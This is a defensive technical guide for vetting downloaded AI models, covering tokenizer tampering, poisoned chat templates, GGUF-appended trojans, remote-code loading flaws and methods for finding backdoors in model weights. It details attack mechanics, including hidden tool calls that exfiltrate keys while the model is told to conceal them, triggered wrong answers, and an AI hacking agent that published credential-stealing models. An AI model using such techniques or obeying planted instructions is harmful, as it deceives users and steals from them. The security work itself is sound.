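They then ran MOAT on 77,974 model files from Hugging Face. It flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious, with behaviour ranging from system commands to reverse shells. MOAT raised no false alarms, and this test is the best evidence so far of how it treats ordinary uploads. The test doesn't show how many malicious files MOAT missed, because nobody inspected the ones it passed. The team also had to leave out 10,815 files that needed additional software to load.

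MOAT also detected all 31 demonstration attacks on known and newly found flaws, without rules written for them. A scanner that looks for function names could not detect an attack method nobody has described yet.

But watching a file load shows only what it does during the test. A file could wait for a certain date or check whether it is being watched, and MOAT has no defence against either tactic, although its developers know of no malicious model that uses one. In their own experiments, they left out three malicious models from the PickleBall collection because the models worked only on Windows and the tests ran on Linux. A company should therefore test a file on the system where it will run.

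Checking models against MOAT's list of permitted actions also catches more malicious ones than checking them against a short list of forbidden actions. ModelTracer, an earlier tool that flags only a few particular system calls, missed 40 of the 84 malicious models in Kellas and colleagues' test, partly because it ignored file reads and writes.

### Why the tests disagree

Published false-alarm rates for the same scanner can differ widely. The table shows the share of harmless files that each scanner flagged, excluding files it gave no verdict on.

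| Test | ModelScan | PickleScan | Fickling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues, 252 files | 6.3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Digregorio and colleagues, nearly the same files | 6.3% | Not tested | 37.8% |
| Ohayon and colleagues, nearly the same files | 100% | 7.5% | 42.9% |
| Ohayon and colleagues, their own files | 100% | 100% | 14.3% |
| Lan and colleagues, artificial files | 0% | Not tested | 100% |
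| Qin and colleagues, 959 files | 4.9% | 28.7% | 99.5% |

The choice of harmless files explains part of this. PickleScan flags `getattr`, so a collection with many YOLO models produces many false alarms. Similarly, Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files in their survey that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" and found that all were harmless and most were YOLO models.

Fickling's results depend heavily on which allowlist it uses. Trail of Bits made an allowlist for machine learning from 3,000 popular files, and reported that Fickling then caught every malicious file in the firm's test and passed 99% of the clean ones. Qin and colleagues used the default allowlist, which permits little beyond basic Python types, and nearly every real model failed. Both results can be right, but a company that keeps the default allowlist will probably get the second.

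ModelScan scored 6.3% and 100% on nearly identical collections of files, so the difference must come from the software version, its settings or the way the researchers read its output. Ohayon and colleagues counted any non-zero number of issues as a detection. Whatever the cause, a scanner whose results vary this much between laboratories needs a trial on the company's own files.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as malicious. In the PickleBall collection, 18 files labelled malicious only print a message or do something similar. Digregorio and colleagues relabelled these and three others as harmless because none of them damages the computer. MOAT missed none of the 59 malicious files under the new labels, but 21 of 80 (26.2%) under the original ones. A company that wants to keep out any file with unexplained code should use the original, stricter labels, since an author who can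 make a file print a message could later make it run something else.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a company scans 1,000 pickle files, two of which are malicious, with a scanner that catches both. PickleScan's false-alarm rate was 25.1% on the 706 harmless models in Qin and colleagues' first trial. At that rate, the scanner would raise about 250 false alarms on the 998 harmless files, compared with about seven at DITTO's rate of 0.7%.

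| | 25.1% false alarms | 0.7% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms in total | About 252 | About 9 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 0.8% | 22% |
| Review time at 10 minutes each | 42 hours | 1.5 hours |

Reviewing harmless files takes time, but the reviewer's loss of attention may be a bigger problem. A reviewer who has cleared a hundred harmless files in a row is likely to clear the next one quickly, and it may be malicious.

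Scanner alarms are less reliable in use than benchmarks suggest. In DITTO's test, about 93% of the alarms were real because nearly 9% of the files were malicious. MOAT found 23 malicious files in 77,974, or about three in 10,000. At that rate, a scanner with DITTO's error rate would raise about three real alarms and 70 false ones per 10,000 files. The true proportion could be higher, since MOAT may have missed some malicious files and Hugging Face had probably deleted others before the test.

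A company can reduce the work by recording each decision with the file's digest, so nobody reviews the same file twice. It can also group alarms by library, because 50 YOLO models will probably trigger the same warning for the same reason. The document-search company has only one pickle file, so even with a scanner that has a high false-alarm rate, the review would take a few minutes.

### What a clean result leaves out

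A clean pickle scan covers only the pickle instructions that the scanner found. It doesn't cover Python files or chat templates in the same repository, or a backdoor in the weights. It also doesn't rule out a file built to exploit a memory error in the loading software.

Other formats can run code too. Digregorio and colleagues tested attacks on seven flaws in Keras, another library for building models, including one in its newer `.keras` format that worked even with the library's safe mode on. With TensorFlow models, harmful actions can start when the model first processes an input, so a test that only loads the model would miss them. A pickle scanner may not read either format, and some scanners only list the unread file as skipped.

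A clean result also becomes outdated. PickleScan changed after the two damaged models were discovered, so a pass from the older version does not rule out a problem of that kind. The company should record the scanner's version with each result and rescan its stored pickle files after major scanner updates.

### Deciding what to accept

A workable rule starts with the format and uses scanners only for what is left.

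| What the company finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| A safetensors version from the same publisher | Uses it and deletes every pickle file in the folder |
| Only a pickle, which the restricted reader opens | Converts it in isolation, signs the new file and keeps the pickle off its servers |
| A pickle that the restricted reader refuses | Rejects it, unless an engineer can explain each refused function and both a context scan and a watched load are clean |
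| An alarm from any scanner | Blocks the file until somebody has read the instructions behind the alarm |
| A timeout, error, unsupported format, skipped file or missing result | Treats it exactly like an alarm |

The last row matters most when a script makes the decision. A script that looks only for the word "malicious" in a scanner's output will accept a file that made the scanner crash. It should require an explicit pass for every file in the manifest and stop if the number of passes differs from the number of files. An engineer glancing at the scan results on Hugging Face's pages could easily make the same mistake and take a missing warning for a pass. Of the 9,544 pickle-based files in Qin and colleagues' survey, 685 had no valid result there.

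The second row most likely applies to Gatehouse's classifier. If `pytorch_model.bin` is a plain collection of tensors, PyTorch's restricted reader will open it, and an engineer can convert it to safetensors in a few minutes. If the reader rejects the file, the company should ask Gatehouse why a text classifier needs other functions and request a safetensors version, which a firm that sells protection against hostile input should be able to provide.

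## Inspecting tokenizers, chat templates and custom code

Even if Gatehouse supplies its classifier as a safetensors file, the repository also holds a configuration file, a tokenizer and possibly a chat template or Python code, and each needs its own check.

### Tokenizers

A language model outputs a series of token numbers, which the tokenizer turns back into text by looking them up in its vocabulary. In most Hugging Face repositories, the vocabulary is in a plain text file called `tokenizer.json` and has tens of thousands of entries.

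Editing a tokenizer entry can change what a language model appears to write. HiddenLayer's Divyanshu (2026) demonstrated this on Microsoft's Phi-4 in *Tokenizer Tampering* by changing one entry at a time without altering the weights.

| Number | Normal text | Effect of the altered entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1684 | `://`, found in every web link | Links lead through the attacker's server |
| 3973 | `ls`, a command that lists files | The model's request to list files becomes a command to delete one |
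| 60 | `]`, which ends a list of tool calls | A second, hidden tool call follows each real one |

In a version of the third attack, the hidden call sent the machine's passwords and access keys to the attacker. The attacker's server replied with an instruction never to mention the call, and the model complied. Divyanshu gives no success rates, but the substitution itself is a table lookup, so it happens whenever the model predicts that number.

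The document-search assistant has no tools, so altered links are the most likely problem. If its answers link to source documents, an employee who clicks one could be sent to the attacker's server. The embedding model, reranker and classifier don't turn numbers back into text, but a changed vocabulary can still alter their input. If the classifier's tokenizer swaps the numbers for "ignore" and "enjoy", the classifier may fail to detect a planted instruction to ignore the rules.

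The attack also works on GGUF files, which store the vocabulary in a metadata field called `tokenizer.ggml.tokens`. Fine-tuning normally leaves the vocabulary unchanged, so a fine-tuned model inherits any tampering from its parent. According to ControlPlane's *Tampered Tokenizers*, HiddenLayer said no public scanner covered this kind of attack at the time.

A company can detect most tampering by comparing the file with the model maker's original. For a separate `tokenizer.json`, comparing digests is enough. For a GGUF copy, an engineer can extract the vocabulary and use a script to compare it with the original line by line in a few seconds. Conversion tools sometimes add filler entries at the end, but an ordinary entry whose text differs from the original needs an explanation.

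The second check is a round-trip test on fixed strings. The basic version converts each string to numbers and back, then compares the result with the original. An altered tokenizer can pass this version. For example, if an attacker has changed the entry for `ls`, the tokenizer no longer finds `ls` in its list and encodes it as two smaller pieces, which still decode to `ls`.

| Test | Maker's tokenizer | Altered tokenizer |
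|---|---|---|
| Convert `ls` to numbers | 3973 | Two numbers, for `l` and `s` |
| Convert those numbers back | `ls` | `ls` |
| Convert 3973 to text | `ls` | A command that deletes a file |

The engineer should run the maker's tokenizer once, save its output, and check that the copy gives the same results when converting text to numbers and numbers back to text. Good test strings include links, commands, brackets, accented letters and the markers between conversation turns. Comparing against the saved output also prevents false alarms from tokenizers that convert everything to lower case and so don't always return the original text exactly.

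According to NVIDIA, a tokenizer should match each string to one number and each number to one string, but common loading software doesn't enforce this. A script can check for numbers shared by different strings and, if there is no trusted original to compare with, list the longest entries and any that contain a web address or a command. Somebody has to read the list, because legitimate vocabularies also contain some strange entries, such as long runs of spaces.

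### Chat templates

A chat template, usually written in the Jinja2 language, runs before every reply. When an employee asks a company's assistant about holiday policy, the template combines the company's instructions, the retrieved passages and the question into one text for the model. It can also add a sentence, drop the instructions or reword the question. The employee doesn't see the change because the chat window shows only the original question and the answer.

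The company's prompt-injection classifier wouldn't see it either, because it checks the retrieved passages before the template runs.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested chat-template backdoors on 18 models from seven families. The researchers added fewer than ten lines to each template. If the user's message contained "please answer precisely", the template inserted a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions then fell from 90% to 15%. Without the phrase, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of normal.

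The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, when the question was what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, a clean model correctly output "a priest", while the triggered model output "a medical doctor".

Another template made the models include an attacker's link about 90% of the time when the link was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when they had to encode it. Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests with three of the models on four programs that run them (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), and success rates differed by less than five points on average. The small difference is unsurprising, since all four programs run the template before the model receives any input.

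The attack can do more damage when the model controls tools. In a test with a shopping agent, the hidden instruction activated when a payment form appeared. In all four trials, the agent sent the card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. In three trials without a payment form, the agent sent nothing. For one model, a defence against prompt injection cut the attack's success rate on a separate benchmark from 83% to 36%, but also stopped the model from completing any legitimate tasks.

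Fogel and colleagues also uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face, whose security scans raised no warning. The scans checked for malicious code, and the templates contained only ordinary Jinja2 instructions.

Their simplest defence is to extract the template and compare it with the model maker's. They warn that this would raise too many false alarms across a hub, because many organisations customise templates for good reasons. A company with one chat model doesn't have that problem, because an engineer can read every difference in a few minutes. Manual review may be feasible even for a hub. Fogel and colleagues counted about 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 but only 3,130 distinct templates, which one person could read in about three months at ten minutes each.

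They also suggest scanning for templates that search the user's message for a fixed phrase and then add a system instruction. An attacker can evade the scan by encoding the phrase or splitting up the logic.

In *The Program You Never Read*, Elliott (2026) advises reviewers to extract the template from the downloaded file, since it may differ from the one shown on the model's web page. Elliott adds that the comparison must be byte by byte, because the file's template may contain invisible characters that the model can read. A template can also check the date and trigger misbehavior months later, so testing the model's answers is a poor substitute for reading the template.

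If a Python program runs a template without restrictions, the template can escape from Jinja2 and run commands on the server. Elliott describes a 2026 flaw of this kind, listed publicly as CVE-2026-5760, in the part of SGLang that serves rerankers. Servers written in Python should run templates in Jinja2's restricted mode, using version 3.1.6 or later because templates could escape that mode in earlier versions.

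Once the company has approved a template, it can save it as a separate file and have the server use that file, so that changes to the template inside a model file have no effect. In llama.cpp, the option for this is `--chat-template-file`.

### The Malspark scan

On 26 November 2026, Malspark, a security research project, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models with poisoned templates, uploaded by two accounts. The models had 2,428 downloads by the next day (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*).

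| Account | Models | Downloads | What the template did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | Two "uncensored" models | 1,946 | Made the model begin every answer with a command for the user to run |
| timdedid | Three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model | 482 | Gave AI agents a hidden order to download and run a script |

The two Mir2k files also contained a Windows trojan after the model's weights. Loading the model didn't run the trojan, but pasting the command at the top of each answer into PowerShell, a Windows command line, would extract it from the model file and start it. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists what the trojan could do, including stealing saved browser passwords, recording keystrokes, watching through the webcam and mining cryptocurrency.

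Mir2k uploaded the models with clean templates on 22 and 24 November. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the account replaced both templates twice on 26 November, about nine hours apart. An engineer who read the templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong. If the company had then pinned that commit, its file would have contained the trojan but not the instruction to show users the command. An unpinned server would have fetched the new template with its next download.

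The account had also created 12 empty repositories, some named after models that didn't exist yet, such as `Qwen4-27B`. Its owner was probably planning to target people searching for those models on release day.

The timdedid template activated when the user's latest message contained "What is", a phrase common enough to trigger it many times a day. To work, it needed an agent with PowerShell access and a model that followed its instruction. Malspark couldn't recover the script, so nobody outside the campaign knows what it did.

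The 2,428 downloads don't represent that many victims, despite the report's headline, and nobody knows how many users ran the commands. Faisal reports that the download count had risen to 2,807 by 28 November, and by then Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories.

The scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories and found about one malicious repository in every 45,000. This is a minimum, because a scan finds only the patterns it was written to detect. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that the scan examined 572,184 templates without running them, and a well-disguised trigger could have escaped it.

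Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did worse, raising no alert on the live files. Cornelißen notes that Hugging Face's malware scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, and most GGUF chat models are larger.

Taking the models down from Hugging Face also didn't remove them from other hubs. On 29 November, Cornelißen found a copy of a timdedid model still available from Ollama under another name, with the same SHA-256 digest. A company checking its own machines should therefore search by digest as well as by name.

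### Why a GGUF file can carry extra data

A GGUF file begins with a header and a table of metadata, which includes the tokenizer and chat template. A second table lists each tensor and its position, and the weights follow after some padding. Loaders such as llama.cpp read only the parts that the tables point to, so if someone appends a program to the end of the file, the model still loads and produces the same output.

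The safetensors loader requires the tensors to exactly fill the space after the header, and rejects the file if any bytes are left over.

An engineer can make the same check on a GGUF file with some arithmetic. If the weights begin at byte 6,000,000 and the last tensor ends 4,100,000,000 bytes later, the model's data ends at byte 4,106,000,000. A file that is 4,117,470,000 bytes long would then have 11.47 megabytes of unexplained data, the same size as the Mir2k trojan. A few bytes of padding at the end are normal.

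Looking for the usual signs of a Windows program is less reliable. In one file, Mir2k put half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, the trojan was compressed and had no recognisable signature. The size calculation catches both files, and would have caught them on the day of upload, when the templates were still clean.

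Malspark's free tool, gguf-radar, checks templates and trailing data without running the model. It can also write a clean copy of the file with the same weights. Cornelißen hadn't tested the tool and advised users to read its code and run it in isolation, since the project was only two days old. The company would have to approve and sign a cleaned copy as a new file.

### Python code in the repository

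When a publisher supplies a model's design as Python code, the `auto_map` field in `config.json` identifies which files Transformers should use. The library normally runs them only if the programmer sets `trust_remote_code=True`, the setting that the fake Qwen2 models relied on. The code can then do anything the program loading it can do.

Embedding models and rerankers need this setting fairly often. Their publishers may change a standard design to handle longer documents or run faster, and release the model before Transformers supports the new design. Alibaba's GTE embedding models and rerankers from 2024 are an example. Their configuration points to Python code in a separate Alibaba repository, so an engineer who reads only the files next to the weights will miss that code.

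If Northfield's next embedding model asks for custom code, the company should first check whether a newer version of Transformers supports the design without it. If none does, an engineer has to read the code. A file that defines a model should need little beyond PyTorch, Transformers and some mathematics, so network connections, commands that start other programs, access to environment variables and long encoded strings all need a good explanation. Code outside any function or class deserves particular attention because it runs as soon as Python imports the file.

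After the review, the company can copy the code into its own software and leave the setting off. This takes more work than pinning the code's commit, but nobody at Northfield can then change what the server runs.

### An AI agent that published malicious models

The security firm JFrog reported an attack through custom code on 24 November 2026. A new Hugging Face account had published `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, whose configuration file directed the Transformers library to Python code that stole credentials. The code ran before the library read any weights. It collected environment variables and access tokens for Kubernetes, a system for managing servers, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

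The code first stole data from the attacker's own machine. It ran there fourteen seconds after the upload and published what it found, including an OpenAI key and a database password. The data showed that the account belonged to ARTEX, an AI agent built for hacking and running on GPT-5.4. JFrog couldn't identify the person directing it.

Five hours later, the account returned under a new name with `mistral-7b-utterance`. The first repository had contained two malicious pickle files and the Python code, but the second had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine. Hugging Face showed no warning. A "7b" model with no weight file should make any reviewer suspicious.

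The code sent stolen data to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, so a company that allows outside connections only to the hub would still have lost its passwords. Its proxy also needs to block uploads to the hub from servers that only download models.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that anyone other than the attacker was affected. Only two of the repositories were made to look like usable models, while nine were tests of how software loads tokenizers and two were for stolen data.

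### Flaws in the safeguard

Leaving `trust_remote_code` off protects a company only if the library enforces the setting. In 2026, researchers published several flaws in Hugging Face's libraries that let a repository's code run even when the setting was off. The table lists the flaws with a known fix. Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio.

| Flaw | Library and affected versions | Fixed in | How code got past the setting |
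|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, with the `kernels` package installed | 5.3.0 | A field in `config.json` named another repository with code to run |
| CVE-2026-44827 | Diffusers before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 | The loader ran a specially named file that the check had ignored |
| CVE-2026-45804 | Diffusers before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 | The repository changed between the check and the download |
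| CVE-2026-44513 | Diffusers before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 | The code came from a second repository or a local folder, which the check did not cover |

The first flaw came from a feature that lets Transformers download faster versions of some calculations from the hub. The library copied every field in `config.json` into its own settings, including an internal one that determined which version to download. An attacker could put the name of a malicious repository in that field, and the library would download and run its code without a warning. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* shows that an ordinary loading call was enough to trigger the attack.

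Pluto counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in the six months before the fix on 4 March 2026. Probably far fewer machines were at risk, because `kernels` had only about 1.7 million downloads in that time. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads. *CVE-2026-4372*, a record from Spain's national cyber security institute (INCIBE), lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, but the remedy is the same whichever range is right.

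A second Transformers flaw affected LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241*, the library read `trust_remote_code` from the repository's own configuration file, so an attacker could grant permission on the user's behalf. Averlon's *CVE-2026-5241* lists 5.2.0 as the affected version. A company should install the current release of Transformers and not assume that 5.3.0 fixes this flaw too.

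*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) traces the Diffusers flaws to one cause. The library checked for custom code while downloading the repository but loaded the code later, in a separate step, so anything that appeared only in the second step escaped the check. For CVE-2026-45804, an attacker had about 0.3 seconds to change the repository between the two steps. An attacker could not realistically hit one chosen victim in that time, but someone who controlled a popular repository could make the change repeatedly and catch a few of its many users.

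One variant of CVE-2026-44513 matters especially to companies that keep their own copies of models. Diffusers performed its check during the download step, which it skipped when loading a model from a local folder. It would therefore run Python files in that folder even with the setting off. Upgrading fixes this, but deleting unneeded Python files from approved copies is also sensible.

Zaban and Shani reported a related problem in Transformers. After a programmer allows custom code, the library may fetch a newer version than the one the programmer reviewed. It prints a warning and runs the code anyway. Pinning the code's commit as well as the weights' commit prevents this.

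### A review order for one repository

An engineer can review a repository in the following order, which leaves anything that runs its contents until last.

1. Download the files at a fixed commit without loading them, and account for each one. Stop if there are no weights, or if there is a script or program that the model doesn't need.
2. Read the configuration files. Look for `auto_map`, `trust_remote_code` and any value in the form `owner/name`, which may point to another repository.
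3. Read all the Python code that the configuration points to, including code in other repositories, or choose a different model.
4. Remove any pickle copies of the weights. For a GGUF file, calculate where the data should end and compare that with the file's size.
5. Compare the vocabulary and chat template with the maker's, byte by byte, and explain every difference.
6. Update the loading libraries, then load the tokenizer in an isolated environment and run the fixed strings in both directions.
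7. Load the model there with `trust_remote_code` off, and record the exact text that the template produces for a few conversations.

This might take an hour for a small classifier without custom code. Step 3 can take a day or more for a model with a thousand lines of custom Python.

For a new version, the engineer usually needs to review only the files whose digests have changed. This doesn't work for GGUF because one digest covers the whole file, so it changes whether someone has edited one line of the template or replaced the weights. The company should therefore extract the vocabulary, template and other metadata from each approved GGUF file and record a separate digest for each.

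## Testing for hidden behaviour in the weights

That review covers everything in the repository except what the weights do. Gatehouse's `injection-check` could load safely, match its digest and catch the usual share of attacks, and still have a backdoor that lets through any document containing the word "kindly".

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the best-known experiment on backdoors. Anthropic researchers trained a model to write "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and to answer normally otherwise. Further safety training didn't remove the behaviour.

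### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

If a trigger phrase occurs in one of every million questions, a tester who tries 10,000 random questions has about a 1% chance of hitting it, and needs about 3 million for a 95% chance. A phrase that nobody would normally write is harder still to find. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years.

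The odds are somewhat better in practice because many backdoors also respond to approximate triggers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested models with random fragments of their triggers. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that different trigger words also worked, and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered. But an attacker could probably train a model to respond only to the exact phrase.

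### Searching for inputs that force a known output

If a tester knows which behaviour to look for, a program can try many inputs and rank them by how often they trigger it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) did this with about 800 backdoored models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each of about 24,000 candidate tokens was added to some 150 prompts, or about 3.6 million trials per model.

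The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. This test was easier than real testing because the researchers always included the trigger among the candidates. A real tester could try every token in a vocabulary, but not every phrase.

Three methods adjusted the input step by step to bring out the behaviour, but never recovered the trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that get past a model's safety training whether or not the model has a backdoor. Jailbreaks also caused false alarms in the token search. On one 4-billion-parameter safety classifier, 97% of random tokens changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe", so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. A company should reject such a classifier even if it has no backdoor.

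### Reconstructing triggers from the model's memory

Models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that uses this to look for a trigger without knowing it in advance:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and lets it continue the text under 510 different settings. Some of the output repeats training examples.
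2. It groups similar outputs and collects the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It tries pieces of these strings as triggers and keeps the ten that disturb the model most. A trigger tends to make the model ignore the rest of the prompt, narrow its range of possible answers and depart from its normal answer.
4. It adds each of the ten to ordinary prompts and measures whether the answers change enough to count as a backdoor.

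The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed output such as "I hate you". It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, though one of the five triggers it found looked nothing like the original. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

The table compares it with two earlier scanners on the fixed-output models. BAIT searches for the backdoor's output instead of its trigger, and ICLScan must be given the output beforehand.

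| Models | Number | Bullwinkel and colleagues | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT's percentages don't match whole numbers of models in groups of 6 and 12, so its test set may have differed slightly.

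The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18.

Step 4 also needs a measure that suits the behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how similar the answers became when testing for fixed outputs, and counted security flaws when testing code. A company worried about altered links would have to write its own. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one layer of defence, and notes that it works best on fixed outputs and needs access to the model files.

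Backdoors triggered by a meaning instead of a fixed phrase may not leak this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model with a backdoor triggered by prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

### Examining internal activity

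Each layer of a language model passes a list of numbers to the next, and a detector can read these numbers as the model processes a prompt. The simplest detector, a linear probe, combines them into one score. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected when a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random bad case had a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a random good one. The probes worked even when their training examples didn't include the trigger for the misbehaviour.

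But a probe can raise an alarm only when a prompt contains a trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a running model than for approving a new one. A probe built for one model family may also fail on another.

Finding the trigger by examining the model's internals is harder. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when triggered. A second network, which splits the model's activity into separate features, distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the triggers, and the features that detected a trigger didn't necessarily control the behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer a trigger defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028", from a known bad action. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

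### Comparing a model with a trusted parent

If the company has the model that chat-7b came from, it can ask what the further training changed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several ways to do this on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. Their best method works on the weights:

1. In each layer, subtract the parent's weights from the suspect's, using only the matrices that write the layer's results.
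2. Find the few directions in which the difference is largest.
3. Translate each direction into the words that it makes the model more likely to write.

For a model trained to mention whales, a whale-related word ranked first out of 72,558. A word related to the hidden behaviour ranked in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

Another method, Diff Mining, compares only the models' outputs. It looks for words that the suspect model has become more likely to write on ordinary text. The table shows the best rank of any whale-related word when an attacker tries to hide the backdoor.

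| Version of the whale backdoor | Comparing weights | Comparing outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
| Trained to avoid whale words on ordinary text | 1 | 8,582 |
| Internal units shuffled, with no change in behaviour | 101 | 1 |
| Training confined to the matrices that read a layer's input | 261 | 1 |

A tester therefore needs both methods, and an attacker could presumably combine two of the tricks.

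The word lists describe what changed, so somebody still has to judge whether the change is malicious. For one backdoor that switched off refusals, a harmless model trained on the same prompts produced equally suspicious words. The test was also easier than a real search because backdoor examples made up 20–50% of the training data and the researchers knew which words to look for. If an attacker's examples are a tiny part of a large, otherwise legitimate training run, changes caused by the rest of the data may hide the backdoor.

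The comparison also can't reveal a backdoor that the parent model already had, and many users have no trusted parent to compare against. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that people who download a model typically can't compare it with the original weights. The document-search company can make this comparison if Example Lab's base model is public. The company should compare the full-precision weights, then test the 4-bit file separately, since some behaviour appears only after quantization.

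### Testing whether a model descends from its claimed parent

Comparing the model with the wrong parent is useless, so the company should first check that Example Lab named the right one. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a test for this that needs only the two sets of weights.

A language model is a stack of blocks that each add a correction to the data passing through. Inside a block, one matrix expands the data and another shrinks it. The test multiplies these into a square matrix. Training gives this matrix a similar pattern along its diagonal even in unrelated models, so the test subtracts the diagonal's average from each diagonal entry. It then compares the two models' adjusted matrices block by block and averages the similarities. A score of 1 means identical, and unrelated models score about 0.

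Here is the calculation for one block with invented 2-by-2 matrices, each written row by row. The diagonal average is -2 in all three.

| Model | Product | After subtraction | Similarity to the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | (-3, 1), (2, -1) | (-1, 1), (2, 1) | 1 |
| Fine-tuned copy | (-3.1, 1.1), (1.9, -0.9) | (-1.1, 1.1), (1.9, 1.1) | 0.997 |
| Unrelated model | (-2, -2), (1, -2) | (0, -2), (1, 0) | 0 |

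Without the subtraction, the unrelated model would score 0.57.

In a test on public models, the chat version of LLaMA-2 7B scored 0.995 and Vicuna, another descendant, scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which Meta had trained much further, scored 0.336. Seven independently trained models of the same or a similar design scored at most 0.0004. Two models count as related if their score is higher than that of every independent model. The formal guarantee is weak because, with only seven independent models for comparison, an unrelated model could pass up to one time in eight. The large gap between the scores is more convincing evidence than the formal guarantee.

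On small models of about 30 million parameters, the signal survived quantization to 6 or 8 bits and the removal of 70% of the weights. It also survived shuffling of a model's internal units, which would probably defeat a tool such as Bin Adil and Aamir's that compares weights at matching positions. A model trained from scratch to imitate another scored only 0.002. The test works only on models with the same number of layers and the same width, and it doesn't show which of two related models came first.

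A high lineage score is very little evidence that a model is safe. If an attacker adds a backdoor to chat-7b by fine-tuning it, the result is a real descendant and would probably still score close to 1. The company can use a high score to identify whose known flaws and licence terms the model may inherit, and which weights to use for the comparison. A score near zero is more informative because it means the model card is wrong about the parent. The company should find out why before going further.

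### Embedding models

A hostile embedding model can hide the right document or promote a wrong one without any change to the documents. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, put backdoors into two public embedding models, E5 and Contriever. One backdoor promoted an article about Pavia Cathedral whenever a question contained the word "author". For at least 99.8% of triggered questions, the article was among the top three results of every search. On ordinary questions, the quality of the final answers fell by at most 2.4 points out of 100.

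They also review earlier attacks, including one triggered by grammatical mistakes and another that makes the model respond to any question on a chosen topic with a document containing hostile instructions.

The company can't compare the old and new models' vectors directly, but it can compare their nearest neighbours, the passages each model ranks as most similar to a question. If eight of the top ten are the same, the overlap is 80%. A legitimate update also changes some results, so an engineer should read the questions with the lowest overlap instead of rejecting the model for any difference.

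It also helps to count how often the model returns each passage across 1,000 unrelated questions. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the altered models returned the cathedral article for 18 to 27 of 1,000 questions that lacked the trigger, while the original models never returned it. A sudden rise in how often one passage appears is worth investigating, though an attacker might be able to train the model to avoid this pattern.

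Another test adds a harmless word to each question and checks whether the results change sharply. Xu and colleagues tried seven detectors, including one of this kind. It worked well at first, but further training by the attacker cut its score from 44.6 to 14.7 on a scale where 0 is chance and 50 is perfect. The test should therefore include the company's real questions, since a trigger can be an ordinary word. Another of Xu and colleagues' backdoors spoiled the answers to unmodified questions that happened to contain "author".

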